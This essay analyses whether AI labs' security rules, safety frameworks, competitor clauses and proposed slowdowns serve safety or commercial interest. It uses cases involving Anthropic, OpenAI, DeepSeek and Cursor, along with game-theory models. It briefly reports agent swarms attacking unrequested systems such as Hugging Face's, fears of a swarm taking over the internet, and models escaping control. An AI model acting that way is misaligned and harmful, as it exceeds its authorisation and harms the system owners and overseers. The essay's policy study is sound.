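Anthropic is one of those trusted technology companies, so it listed protection from its own competitors as a national security matter. This makes the rule harder to dismiss as a pretext, because a company using one would normally keep quiet about its commercial reason. But the rule also assumes that what is good for American AI companies is good for security. Anthropic has an argument for this assumption, which it also uses to support chip export controls.

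In one respect the rule fits the security reason better than the commercial one. Anthropic's terms already stopped customers of any nationality from using Claude to build competing products. The ownership rule also excludes customers with no such plans, such as the overseas office of a Chinese-owned retailer, and turning them away gives Anthropic no competitive advantage. But a lab can check who owns a customer much more easily than what the customer does with the answers, so a broad rule might be the only practical way to keep out the few who distil.

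Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports the only published figure for the cost, which an executive told the Financial Times would be in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million a year would be about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. The true cost could be lower, because a company has an incentive to make its sacrifices sound large and lost revenue isn't the same as lost profit. Anthropic was short of computing power that summer, so it could probably sell some of the freed capacity to other customers. The cost could also be higher, because Anthropic's customers were increasing their spending very quickly and the excluded ones might have done the same.

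Anthropic seems to have gained little from any losses the rule caused its rivals. The executive expected some of the business to go to competitors, and some of those were probably American, since Anthropic was the first major American AI company to adopt such a rule. If the rule slowed Chinese labs, OpenAI and Google would also benefit, though only Anthropic had given up business for it. A company that cared only about profit would have preferred a rule that applied to all three.

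The rule didn't keep determined distillers out either. Exame reports that, by Anthropic's count, operators linked to Alibaba used over 3,500 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Companies that obeyed the rule lost access, while those willing to lie kept using Claude until Anthropic caught them. The rule gave Anthropic grounds to close the fraudulent accounts, but finding them took technical work.

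The rule also put Anthropic publicly on the side of officials who wanted to keep American AI away from China. If the company hoped for political goodwill in return, it got little. Sacks accused it of regulatory capture the next month, and the administration banned it from the Pentagon four months after that. Amodei has since cited the rule as proof of the company's sincerity, and given these gains and losses, the rule does look like a poor investment for a company that wanted only money.

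### Refusals without a safety reason

Anthropic had cut off two other customers earlier that summer, without claiming that it did so to protect anyone. One was Windsurf, which makes a coding tool that runs on other companies' models. In June 2025, after reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf for $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all of its direct supply of Claude 3.x models. Windsurf got less than a week's notice, according to Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025). The Decoder reported that Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, explained that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". He also mentioned limited computing power.

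OpenAI never bought Windsurf. Google hired Windsurf's executives and key staff, and the rest of the company merged with Cognition, another maker of coding software. By July 16, paying users again had direct access to Claude, now in newer models. Anthropic was adding computing capacity, which may have helped, but a simpler explanation for the quick return is that OpenAI was no longer buying Windsurf.

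On August 1 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API, the connection through which other software uses Claude. Anthropic said OpenAI's engineers had been using its coding tools shortly before the launch of GPT-5. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude "to build a competing product or service". OpenAI replied that it had only been comparing models, a standard industry practice, and that it hadn't cut off Anthropic.

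Some of these comparisons concerned safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* says that OpenAI had tested how Claude handled prompts about child sexual abuse material and self-harm, as well as coding and creative writing. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. Crouse reported that this included OpenAI, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic had left that unclear. Either way, safety was now a reason to keep access open, because a complete ban would have protected Anthropic's business at the public's expense by stopping a well-equipped rival from looking for faults in Claude.

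When a lab offers no safety reason, an outsider can judge the refusal as an ordinary business dispute, without estimating how many attacks it prevented. Each of these refusals also concerned only one company, and the one affecting Windsurf ended once the threat of a takeover had passed. The ownership rule, by contrast, applies to companies that Anthropic has no dispute with, and Anthropic announced it along with a call for export controls, which would apply to everyone else.

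The two earlier cut-offs show that Anthropic was willing to withhold Claude from a rival for commercial reasons alone. Someone there probably thought about competition when writing the ownership rule a month later. But while competition almost completely explains the cut-offs, which protected Anthropic's coding business against its closest competitor, it only partly explains the ownership rule, which gave up paying customers in many other industries.

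### Cursor and the return of the security reason

Cutting a rival off from a model can encourage the rival to build its own. In January 2026 Anthropic stopped engineers at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, from using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. xAI's co-founder told staff that they would accept the loss of productivity and speed up work on their own coding models, according to State of AI's *OpenAI Cut Cursor Off Over Musk* (2026).

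Musk's SpaceX bought Cursor's parent company that August for $60 billion in shares. Two weeks later OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed November 12 as the date. It withheld its newer models immediately. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, citing Musk's admission under oath that xAI had distilled OpenAI's data. It also said that as models become more capable, it needs more assurance about who runs them and under what controls.

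OpenAI was now using a security argument against another American company that sells a rival model. It gave up little by refusing, since Cursor's chief executive put OpenAI's share of the tool's traffic at about 5%. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, so the models' answers will still reach software that SpaceX owns. That somewhat weakens the security argument, although OpenAI will at least deal directly with each customer and can shut down suspicious accounts.

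Musk's admission also shows that distillation isn't only a Chinese practice. Anthropic's warnings about authoritarian governments don't apply to xAI, but copying harms OpenAI commercially in the same way whoever does it. OpenAI has objected to distillation by both Chinese and American companies. National security would be the natural explanation if labs pursued the Chinese distillers and ignored the American ones.

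Anthropic had broader contractual grounds than OpenAI for leaving Cursor, because its terms ban building competing products as well as training competing models. But hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude inside Cursor. It gave no reason, but State of AI suggests two: Claude is the most heavily used family of models in Cursor, which makes the tool an important source of revenue, and Anthropic has rented computing power from SpaceX since May. A year earlier, Anthropic had abandoned Windsurf over a mere report of a takeover.

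A lab that enforces its commercial terms only when convenient is acting like any other business. But it should apply a security rule more strictly, because needing a customer doesn't make that customer safer. It would be revealing to know whether Anthropic has ever made an exception to the ownership rule for a company it needed as much as it needs SpaceX.

### OpenAI's request to the White House

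A lab can also ask the government to shut out a rival. In March 2025, OpenAI's head of global affairs answered the Trump administration's call for suggestions for an AI Action Plan with a 15-page submission (Lehane, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) covered the part about DeepSeek under the heading "If you can't beat them, ban them?"

OpenAI wanted to sort countries into three tiers, with Tier I for those committed to "democratic AI" and Tier III for China and its allies. To protect American intellectual property, the security requirements for data centres in Tier I "could include" a ban on Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's chips, and on Chinese "models that violate user privacy and create security risks". It isn't clear whether OpenAI meant all Chinese models or only those with these faults. This is narrower than a general ban, but it would still affect many businesses, because they run most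 of their AI in data centres.

Lehane argued that the Chinese Communist Party could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models. He called the company "state-subsidized" and "state-controlled", and said Chinese law required it to hand over user data on demand. He also said its models were more willing to explain crimes such as identity fraud. The submission links to a security evaluation by the technology company Cisco, but it gives no evidence for the subsidy.

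Internet Governance Project (2025), an academic critique, denied that DeepSeek was subsidised or that the state controlled its use. It also accused OpenAI of confusing DeepSeek's app, which runs on servers in China, with its model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The warning about user data is a good reason to avoid the app, but it doesn't apply in the same way to a copy of the model in an American data centre, because DeepSeek doesn't operate that copy. A hidden flaw in the model could survive the download, but Lehane wrote only that the party might compel DeepSeek to create one.

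Elsewhere in OpenAI's submission, Lehane suggested a less restrictive remedy, in which the government would test foreign models for back doors and malign influence. Such tests would address hidden flaws directly and leave a harmless Chinese model on the market. By Yandle's method of reading a rule's details, the proposed ban resembles the scrubber requirement that kept cleaner coal from gaining an advantage. An official worried about sabotage could reply that no test can yet rule it out.

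OpenAI had commercial reasons to fear DeepSeek. Michigan Public (2025) reported that in January 2025 DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. DeepSeek also claimed to have developed its R1 model for a small fraction of what OpenAI's models cost. OpenAI made most of its money from ChatGPT subscriptions, which are harder to sell when a rival gives away something similar. Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told GZERO Media (2025) that the submission was a "competitive play" by a company under pressure to lower its prices. Laura Caroli, a researcher at a Washington think tank, agreed that OpenAI was using national security to advance its commercial goals, though she accepted that DeepSeek had safety and privacy problems.

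The submission uses the language of a sales plan. It recommends a "commercial growth lens" for export policy and divides the world by "Total Addressable Market" and "Serviceable Addressable Market", terms companies use to estimate how much they could sell. It also cites the threat from China as a reason to override state AI laws and to let labs train on copyrighted work, both of which would save OpenAI money. The threat may be real in every case, but OpenAI uses it to support so many requests that each one needs to be checked separately.

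In Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan*, Lehane said the goal was for the United States to prevail in building democratic AI, which would create freedoms for individuals. Some people without a stake in OpenAI also found merit in the proposals. Cole McFaul of Georgetown University agreed with much of the submission but worried that some of the most influential advisers on AI were "those with the most to gain".

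OpenAI might also have known things that outsiders didn't. Two months earlier it had said it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). Oddly, the submission doesn't mention distillation, which would have been a stronger argument than the subsidy.

Many people found OpenAI's complaint about DeepSeek funny, because OpenAI had trained its own models on other people's work without asking. Engadget titled its article *OpenAI suddenly thinks intellectual property theft is not cool, actually*. OpenAI could answer that DeepSeek broke a contract, whereas its own training relied on copyright law's exception for fair use. The charge of hypocrisy is reasonable, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese models are dangerous.

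*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the US government had not imposed a general ban on Chinese models by October 2026 and had instead relied on narrower measures, such as banning them from government purchases.

### Distillation and chips since then

Both labs have become more explicit about distillation. In a February 2026 memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and of using new, disguised methods to get round its defences, according to Taipei Times (2026). "Free-ride" is a commercial complaint about who pays for research. Anthropic published its accusations against the three Chinese labs later that month, accused Alibaba in June, and gave the much larger figure for Alibaba in September. That week, the FBI and other American agencies named six Chinese companies that they said had been systematically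 mining American models since 2024.

These defences have begun to work. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), the Chinese developer Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, and a person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on increasingly effective safeguards against distillation. This is some evidence, though from anonymous sources, that distillation mattered to Chinese progress. A US official told The Straits Times that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up, but two people who know the Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, including better engineering.

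This dispute affects the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which Anthropic has long supported. Amodei explained why in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. He argued that neither America nor China will dare to slow down if they are level, but that America might spend six months of a two-year lead making its models safe. Export controls widen the lead without requiring American labs to go faster. He also described DeepSeek's rise in business terms, saying "The new fact here is that there's a new competitor."

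The argument works only if American labs use some of their lead to work on safety. If they keep racing one another, the controls give them less foreign competition, and the public gets little of the promised caution. Amodei admitted that the plan might be futile.

Export controls also cost Anthropic much less than its ownership rule did, because chip makers lose the sales. Labs may even save money, since computing is their largest expense and Chinese demand pushes up its price. A week after new American limits on Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect in November 2026, The Business Times noted that Asian data centres were approaching American clients to replace Chinese ones. The price of renting an advanced Nvidia chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, though other factors may have contributed. Anthropic's support for export controls is therefore weaker evidence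 of its sincerity than the ownership rule, even if the controls do more for security.

OpenAI's clearest statement on chips still seems to be its March 2025 submission. The company wanted to keep the controls on China and extend them to chips for running models at scale and to parts for making chips. It also wanted to remove the caps on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. Together, these policies would hold back Chinese rivals and enlarge the market for American AI. Someone who feared China and trusted America's allies would also recommend roughly the same policies.

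Critics doubt that chip controls work. Brookings argued after DeepSeek's success that scarcity had forced Chinese engineers to innovate in ways that Americans with plenty of chips had not. Anthropic replied in 2026 that much of the apparent innovation came from distilling American models, and that distilling at scale takes advanced chips. It concluded that distillation strengthens the case for controls. This reasoning risks being circular, because slow Chinese progress would count as proof that the controls work, and fast progress as proof that China should get fewer chips and less access to Claude.

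The November restrictions offer a better test. People familiar with the matter say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If that happens while American labs keep distillers out, Chinese developers will have to rely much more on their own ideas, and their progress will show how good those ideas are. Such a delay would give Amodei some of the lead he wanted for safety work, and would also leave American labs' customers waiting longer for a cheap alternative.

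## Safety promises that depend on what rivals do

A company can also make its safety policy depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, which it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. The framework tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High could make existing ways to cause severe harm easier, and one rated Critical could create new ones. OpenAI committed to having adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and to protecting a Critical model even during development.

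It also gave itself an exception. If another frontier lab releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company attached four conditions. It would:

- rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
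- keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The full clause in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also requires OpenAI to share information to back up the last point, which makes it a little stricter. It is also a little broader, because a rival can trigger it by developing such a system, even without releasing it.

### A promise to match

Game theory can explain why a clause like this might make everyone more careful. Suppose two labs can each keep their safeguards or drop them to save money and time. The numbers below are each lab's private benefit, in made-up units.

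| | Rival keeps safeguards | Rival drops safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps safeguards | 3 each | Company 0, rival 4 |
| Company drops safeguards | Company 4, rival 0 | 1 each |

If neither lab can influence the other, each does better by dropping its safeguards, whatever the other does. It gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other lab keeps its own, and 1 instead of 0 if the other lab drops theirs. So both labs drop their safeguards and get 1 each, although they would each get 3 if both kept them.

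Now suppose the company promises to do whatever its rival does. If the rival believes this, it expects to get 3 if it keeps its safeguards and 1 if it drops them, because the company would drop its own too. So the rival keeps them, and the company also gets 3. Even a lab that cared only about money would want to make this promise if it could make it believable.

The company's threat to drop its safeguards if its rival does is easy to believe, because it would then get more by following. Its promise to keep them as long as the rival does is harder to believe, since it could get 4 by dropping them. OpenAI's clause states the threat, but the promise depends on the rest of the framework, which OpenAI can rewrite.

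The company also has to notice cheating quickly. The rival gets 4 until the company notices and 1 afterwards, so it gains by cheating if the delay lasts more than two-thirds of the time it cares about. If the rival cares only about its next release, a delay of a few months could be enough.

### When the company judges its rival

In practice the company may respond to things the rival didn't do. Let *p* be the chance that the company drops its safeguards when the rival really has dropped its own, and *q* the chance that it drops them when the rival has not. The rival can then expect 3 − 3*q* from keeping its safeguards and 4 − 3*p* from dropping them. It keeps them only if:

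*p* − *q* > 1/3

A company that matches its rival perfectly has a *p* of 1 and a *q* of 0, and passes the test easily. A company that responds to 80% of real defections but also drops its safeguards 60% of the time when the rival hasn't defected fails the test, and the rival does better by dropping its own safeguards. The promise works only if the company's behaviour closely follows the rival's.

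A company that alone decides whether its rival has defected is tempted to accuse it falsely. It can then use the clause to drop its safeguards without penalty, get a payoff of 4 instead of 3, and blame the rival.

OpenAI itself would judge whether its clause applies, with a group of its safety staff making recommendations and its leadership deciding. The public announcement and the shared information would make a false accusation risky, because the accused lab could respond. But OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause, since the safety group's ordinary review of a new model considers the risk that other companies' dangerous models already pose. The four conditions don't apply to these reviews, though OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

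Labs could also weaken their safeguards through honest mistakes. Suppose two labs have the same clause, and each has safeguards worth 100 points. Neither can see all of the other's precautions, so each underestimates them by 10 points. The first lab thinks the second is at 90 and lowers its own safeguards to 95, believing it is still 5 points more careful. The second lab mistakes that 95 for 85 and lowers its own to 90. They can continue like this for a long time, each sincerely believing it is the more careful lab. Sharing information would stop this only if it corrected the underestimates.

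OpenAI has already had one dispute over what its own rules require. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated High for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and the requirement applied only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought the wording was clear. No outside body could settle the dispute before the release. Since OpenAI and its critics can't agree on its own rules, they are unlikely to agree on whether a competitor's safeguards are "comparable".

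### The argument over OpenAI's clause

Several critics saw the clause as an admission that competition would decide how careful OpenAI was. Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, said of the new framework that "the race to the bottom is speeding up" (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, thought the clause signalled that none of its safety promises was "carved in stone". Adler also accused OpenAI of quietly reducing its commitments, but over a different change, the end of required tests for fine-tuned models (ones given extra training for a particular use). He was happy overall that OpenAI had updated the document.

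The defence is that if only one company keeps its safeguards, it may lose the market to the least careful lab. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from a rival's unguarded model, OpenAI's refusals will annoy honest customers without stopping many attackers. OpenAI's third condition, that overall risk must not rise much, limits the clause to roughly this case.

I find no equivalent argument for accidents.

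A second lab's poorly controlled model can escape or misbehave whether or not the first lab's does, so each lab that weakens its safeguards adds a separate risk.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic later called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

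Anthropic's promise to pause was never unconditional. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point to an exception that at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, broadened the exception so that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic would also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act. Anthropic therefore had a competitor clause six months before OpenAI, but it was in a footnote, and many people thought the promise to pause was binding.

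In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They include security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months.

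Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. That delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic would then delay until it was at least as careful as they were.

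The second promise is the half of the matching strategy that requires a sacrifice, but a company with many competitors can easily escape it. If there are four competitors and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is only 41%. In a close race with one careless lab, neither promise to delay applies.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a different starting point. Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could lower if rivals were careless. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals are careful or far behind. This might make little difference if everyone could see what the others were doing. But when nobody is sure, the new policy doesn't call for the stronger safeguards that the old one did.

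### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason was that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

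Anthropic (2026) also cited the difficulty of persuading anyone else to act when tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a danger threshold. It added that the US government had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to achieve the strictest security alone. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous abilities. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result, but the pressure is still a problem, because a strict rule can make a company less honest about when the rule applies.

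Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and used the exception if that situation did arise, but it would then have had to judge a particular rival's safeguards and take the problem to the government. Anthropic avoided both by changing the policy early. But if it already expected to break the promise, saying so before anyone relied on it in an emergency was more honest.

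Williams and Freund mildly favoured the change for that reason. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they valued the new risk reports. Still, they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have alarmed the public more than a report will, even one that admits the risk is too high. They also argued that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. Anthropic's lobbying that summer partly answered this objection, though its draft federal bill partly revived it.

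Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' promises, was harsher. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic had published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law, which left it free to weaken its more detailed policy without breaking the law. OpenAI also published a separate document for legal purposes in May 2026 and described its Preparedness Framework as including practices that go beyond current legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026).

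In November 2026, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the organisers also cited Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Tegmark, who had criticised OpenAI's framework the year before, also signed. The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably didn't all want Anthropic to pause. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but Anthropic can answer it with its argument about careless rivals if that argument is right.

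In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence to the policy clarifying that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). Every company has that freedom, so the sentence gives rivals no assurance that Anthropic will pause.

### Commitments with penalties

A promise is easier to rely on if breaking it brings a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers who race in pairs for a large prize. In each round, a safe developer pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves faster. An unsafe developer may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Over time, developers tend to copy whoever is doing best.

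If unsafe developers are *s* times as fast as safe ones, developers as a group earn more by being unsafe when the risk of disaster is below 1 − 1/*s*. When the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), they move towards safety without any help. For an *s* of 1.5, these limits are about 33% and 78%. When the risk is between the two limits, developers would earn more if all were safe, but most end up unsafe.

Han and colleagues then let each pair agree to be safe before the race. A developer who signs and cheats loses speed as a punishment, but one who refuses to sign faces no penalty. In the lower part of the middle range, the most successful developers sign, act safely only if the other developer also signs, and punish cheats. Conditional promises can therefore spread and make a race safer. They also leave developers free to take risks when the danger is low, whereas punishing every unsafe developer discourages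 risks that would have paid off.

These results assume that developers can see cheating and punish it effectively. When punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers sign the agreement and then break it. An outside institution can punish cheats instead, with similar results, but a smaller penalty makes the middle range less safe.

The model also leaves out harm to the public. In a disaster, the unsafe developer loses its winnings and nobody else is hurt, so "better" means better for the developers. If a disaster also killed people, unsafe development would be worth the risk much less often.

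OpenAI and Anthropic have no agreement of this kind. Under its clause, OpenAI would respond to a careless rival by lowering its own safeguards, which takes away some of the rival's advantage but doesn't slow the rival down. The law adds only a small penalty, since Gallagher gives the maximum fine under SB 53 as $1 million per violation. This situation is much closer to the version of the model in which cheats survive.

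### Whether either company has used its clause

Neither company appears to have publicly invoked its competitor clause. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, so the lack of one is reasonably good evidence that OpenAI hasn't used it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI hasn't considered rivals' models in ordinary reviews, because it can do that without an announcement. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the feared situation hadn't arisen, which suggests that it never used its old exception either.

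In August 2026, however, OpenAI slowed its own training after a security incident and early signs that its Astra model might rate as Critical for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced stricter monitoring and security without mentioning the clause. Astra then became the first model to trigger the framework's toughest safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*.

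OpenAI later cited a pause in its work as an example of a choice it had to make without knowing whether other labs apply comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Without knowing this, OpenAI can't meet its own first condition, which requires it to rigorously confirm that a rival has fallen short. It now wants common standards so that careful developers don't lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Such standards could also provide the shared evidence that a matching promise needs.

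A company that wants weaker rules can change the whole policy, which is easier than invoking a clause. OpenAI did this in April 2025, when it dropped its rule against releasing any model above "medium" risk and began to allow riskier ones with safeguards. Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. OpenAI's four conditions cover only adjustments under the clause, so it can rewrite the framework without accusing a rival of anything. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework again, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

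## Slowing down and holding models back

A lab that delays a model to make it safer gives its rivals time to catch up, unless they delay too. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. The same risk also explains why a leading company might welcome a slowdown that binds everybody.

### A four-month lead

Suppose one lab is four months ahead of its closest follower, so the follower can match each of the leader's models four months after release. The leader releases a model today and plans a better one for month six. If nobody pauses, the leader has the best model for four months, the two labs are level for two, and then the leader is ahead for another four.

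Now suppose the leader stops all work for six weeks after the first release while the follower keeps working. The leader's second model comes out in the middle of month eight, and the follower still matches it at the end of month ten, so the lead has shrunk to two and a half months.

If both labs pause for the same six weeks, the leader keeps its four-month lead. Its current model also stays ahead six weeks longer, because the follower now takes five and a half months to match it.

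| Who pauses for six weeks | First model ahead for | Labs level for | Second model ahead for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Leader only | 4 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Both | 5.5 months | 2 months | 4 months |
| Follower only | 5.5 months | 0.5 months | 5.5 months |

A company in second place that cared only about money would refuse a joint pause, or ask for something in return, because the pause would leave it selling the second-best model for another six weeks.

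The leader gains less from a joint pause than it appears to in the table. The pause prolongs current conditions by six weeks but delays everything that follows, including the leader's own next model. Those weeks are worth a lot to a company that expects its position to get worse, but much less to one like Anthropic, whose fast-growing revenue depends heavily on new models.

The lead could also shrink during a joint pause for several reasons. The most obvious is that a company outside the agreement gains on everyone inside it. According to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the American labs, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If a Chinese lab starts eight months behind and works through five six-week pauses, it ends up about five weeks behind.

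Distillation is another problem, because the leader's best model stays on sale during the pause. A follower can spend that time collecting the model's answers, then train on them once the pause ends.

Even a follower that keeps to the agreement may catch up, because the agreement would probably stop only large training runs. The follower's researchers could still clean their data, fix mistakes and study what the leader had published. If this saves them a month when training restarts, a four-month lead shrinks to three months. The leader's researchers would keep working too, but they have less to learn from the follower.

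### Amodei's proposal

Amodei (2026) proposed the best-known plan for slowing down together in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on September 12. He called for it because AI had begun to speed up AI development, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He worried that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

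Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to bring in authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. Some kinds of coordination would need government support, partly because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

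Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". This agrees with the table, as long as everyone who matters joins. The sentence is poor evidence about his motives, because a leader who wanted to freeze the competition would say the same thing as someone who sincerely wanted a slowdown and had to reassure companies that joining wouldn't ruin them.

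Anthropic may not have been the leader, either. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra nine days earlier. The German article *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) cites figures from Ramp, a company that tracks business spending, in which Astra took about 13% of companies' AI spending and Anthropic's Claude Fable about 8%. If OpenAI was ahead, a pause would have preserved its lead over Anthropic. Both companies would still have kept their lead over everyone else, so it makes more sense to suspect the pair of self-interest than Anthropic alone.

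### Supporters and critics

Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support. Altman added that OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* (2026), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described Hassabis as more cautious than Altman and Musk.

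Musk's support is the hardest to attribute to greed. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If so, Musk's xAI was a follower and stood to lose from a joint pause. But none of the three men had to slow anything down. President Trump soon rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and a company risks little by endorsing a pause that the government has refused to organise.

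Many of the labs' employees had already asked for something similar. In July, 1,224 of them signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signers wanted the option to slow down later and weren't asking for a slowdown yet.

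Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Amodei was genuinely concerned but said that his proposals "all benefit Anthropic" and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. He observed that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf's claim that all the proposals benefit Anthropic is too sweeping, because the proposed slowdown would help the company much less if OpenAI were ahead.

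Karpf is more convincing about the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf also expected that evaluators who worked at Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay would eventually apply for jobs there. A law could require labs to admit evaluators, and Amodei did ask governments to impose that requirement on other labs. But the evaluators would still be tempted by jobs at the labs unless somebody also paid them well.

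In his September post, Sacks mocked Anthropic and OpenAI for wanting evaluators to police weaker competitors. He had a point about those competitors, because if the two leaders really are several months ahead of everyone else, they could slow down together for part of that time and stay in front. They would still have to trust each other, and evaluators could help with that even if no other company took part.

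In China, the state-run Global Times called the plan an attempt to restrain the country through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quotes it. Amodei had openly listed the American lead among the things a slowdown would preserve. A global pause would leave Chinese labs behind for longer, so the objection makes sense whether or not the newspaper cares about safety. A pause that bound only democratic countries would help China catch up, unless they also tightened controls on chips, as Amodei wants.

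### Holding back Mythos

A lab can also finish a model and not sell it. The lab loses revenue, but its own researchers can keep using the model, so its research needn't slow down.

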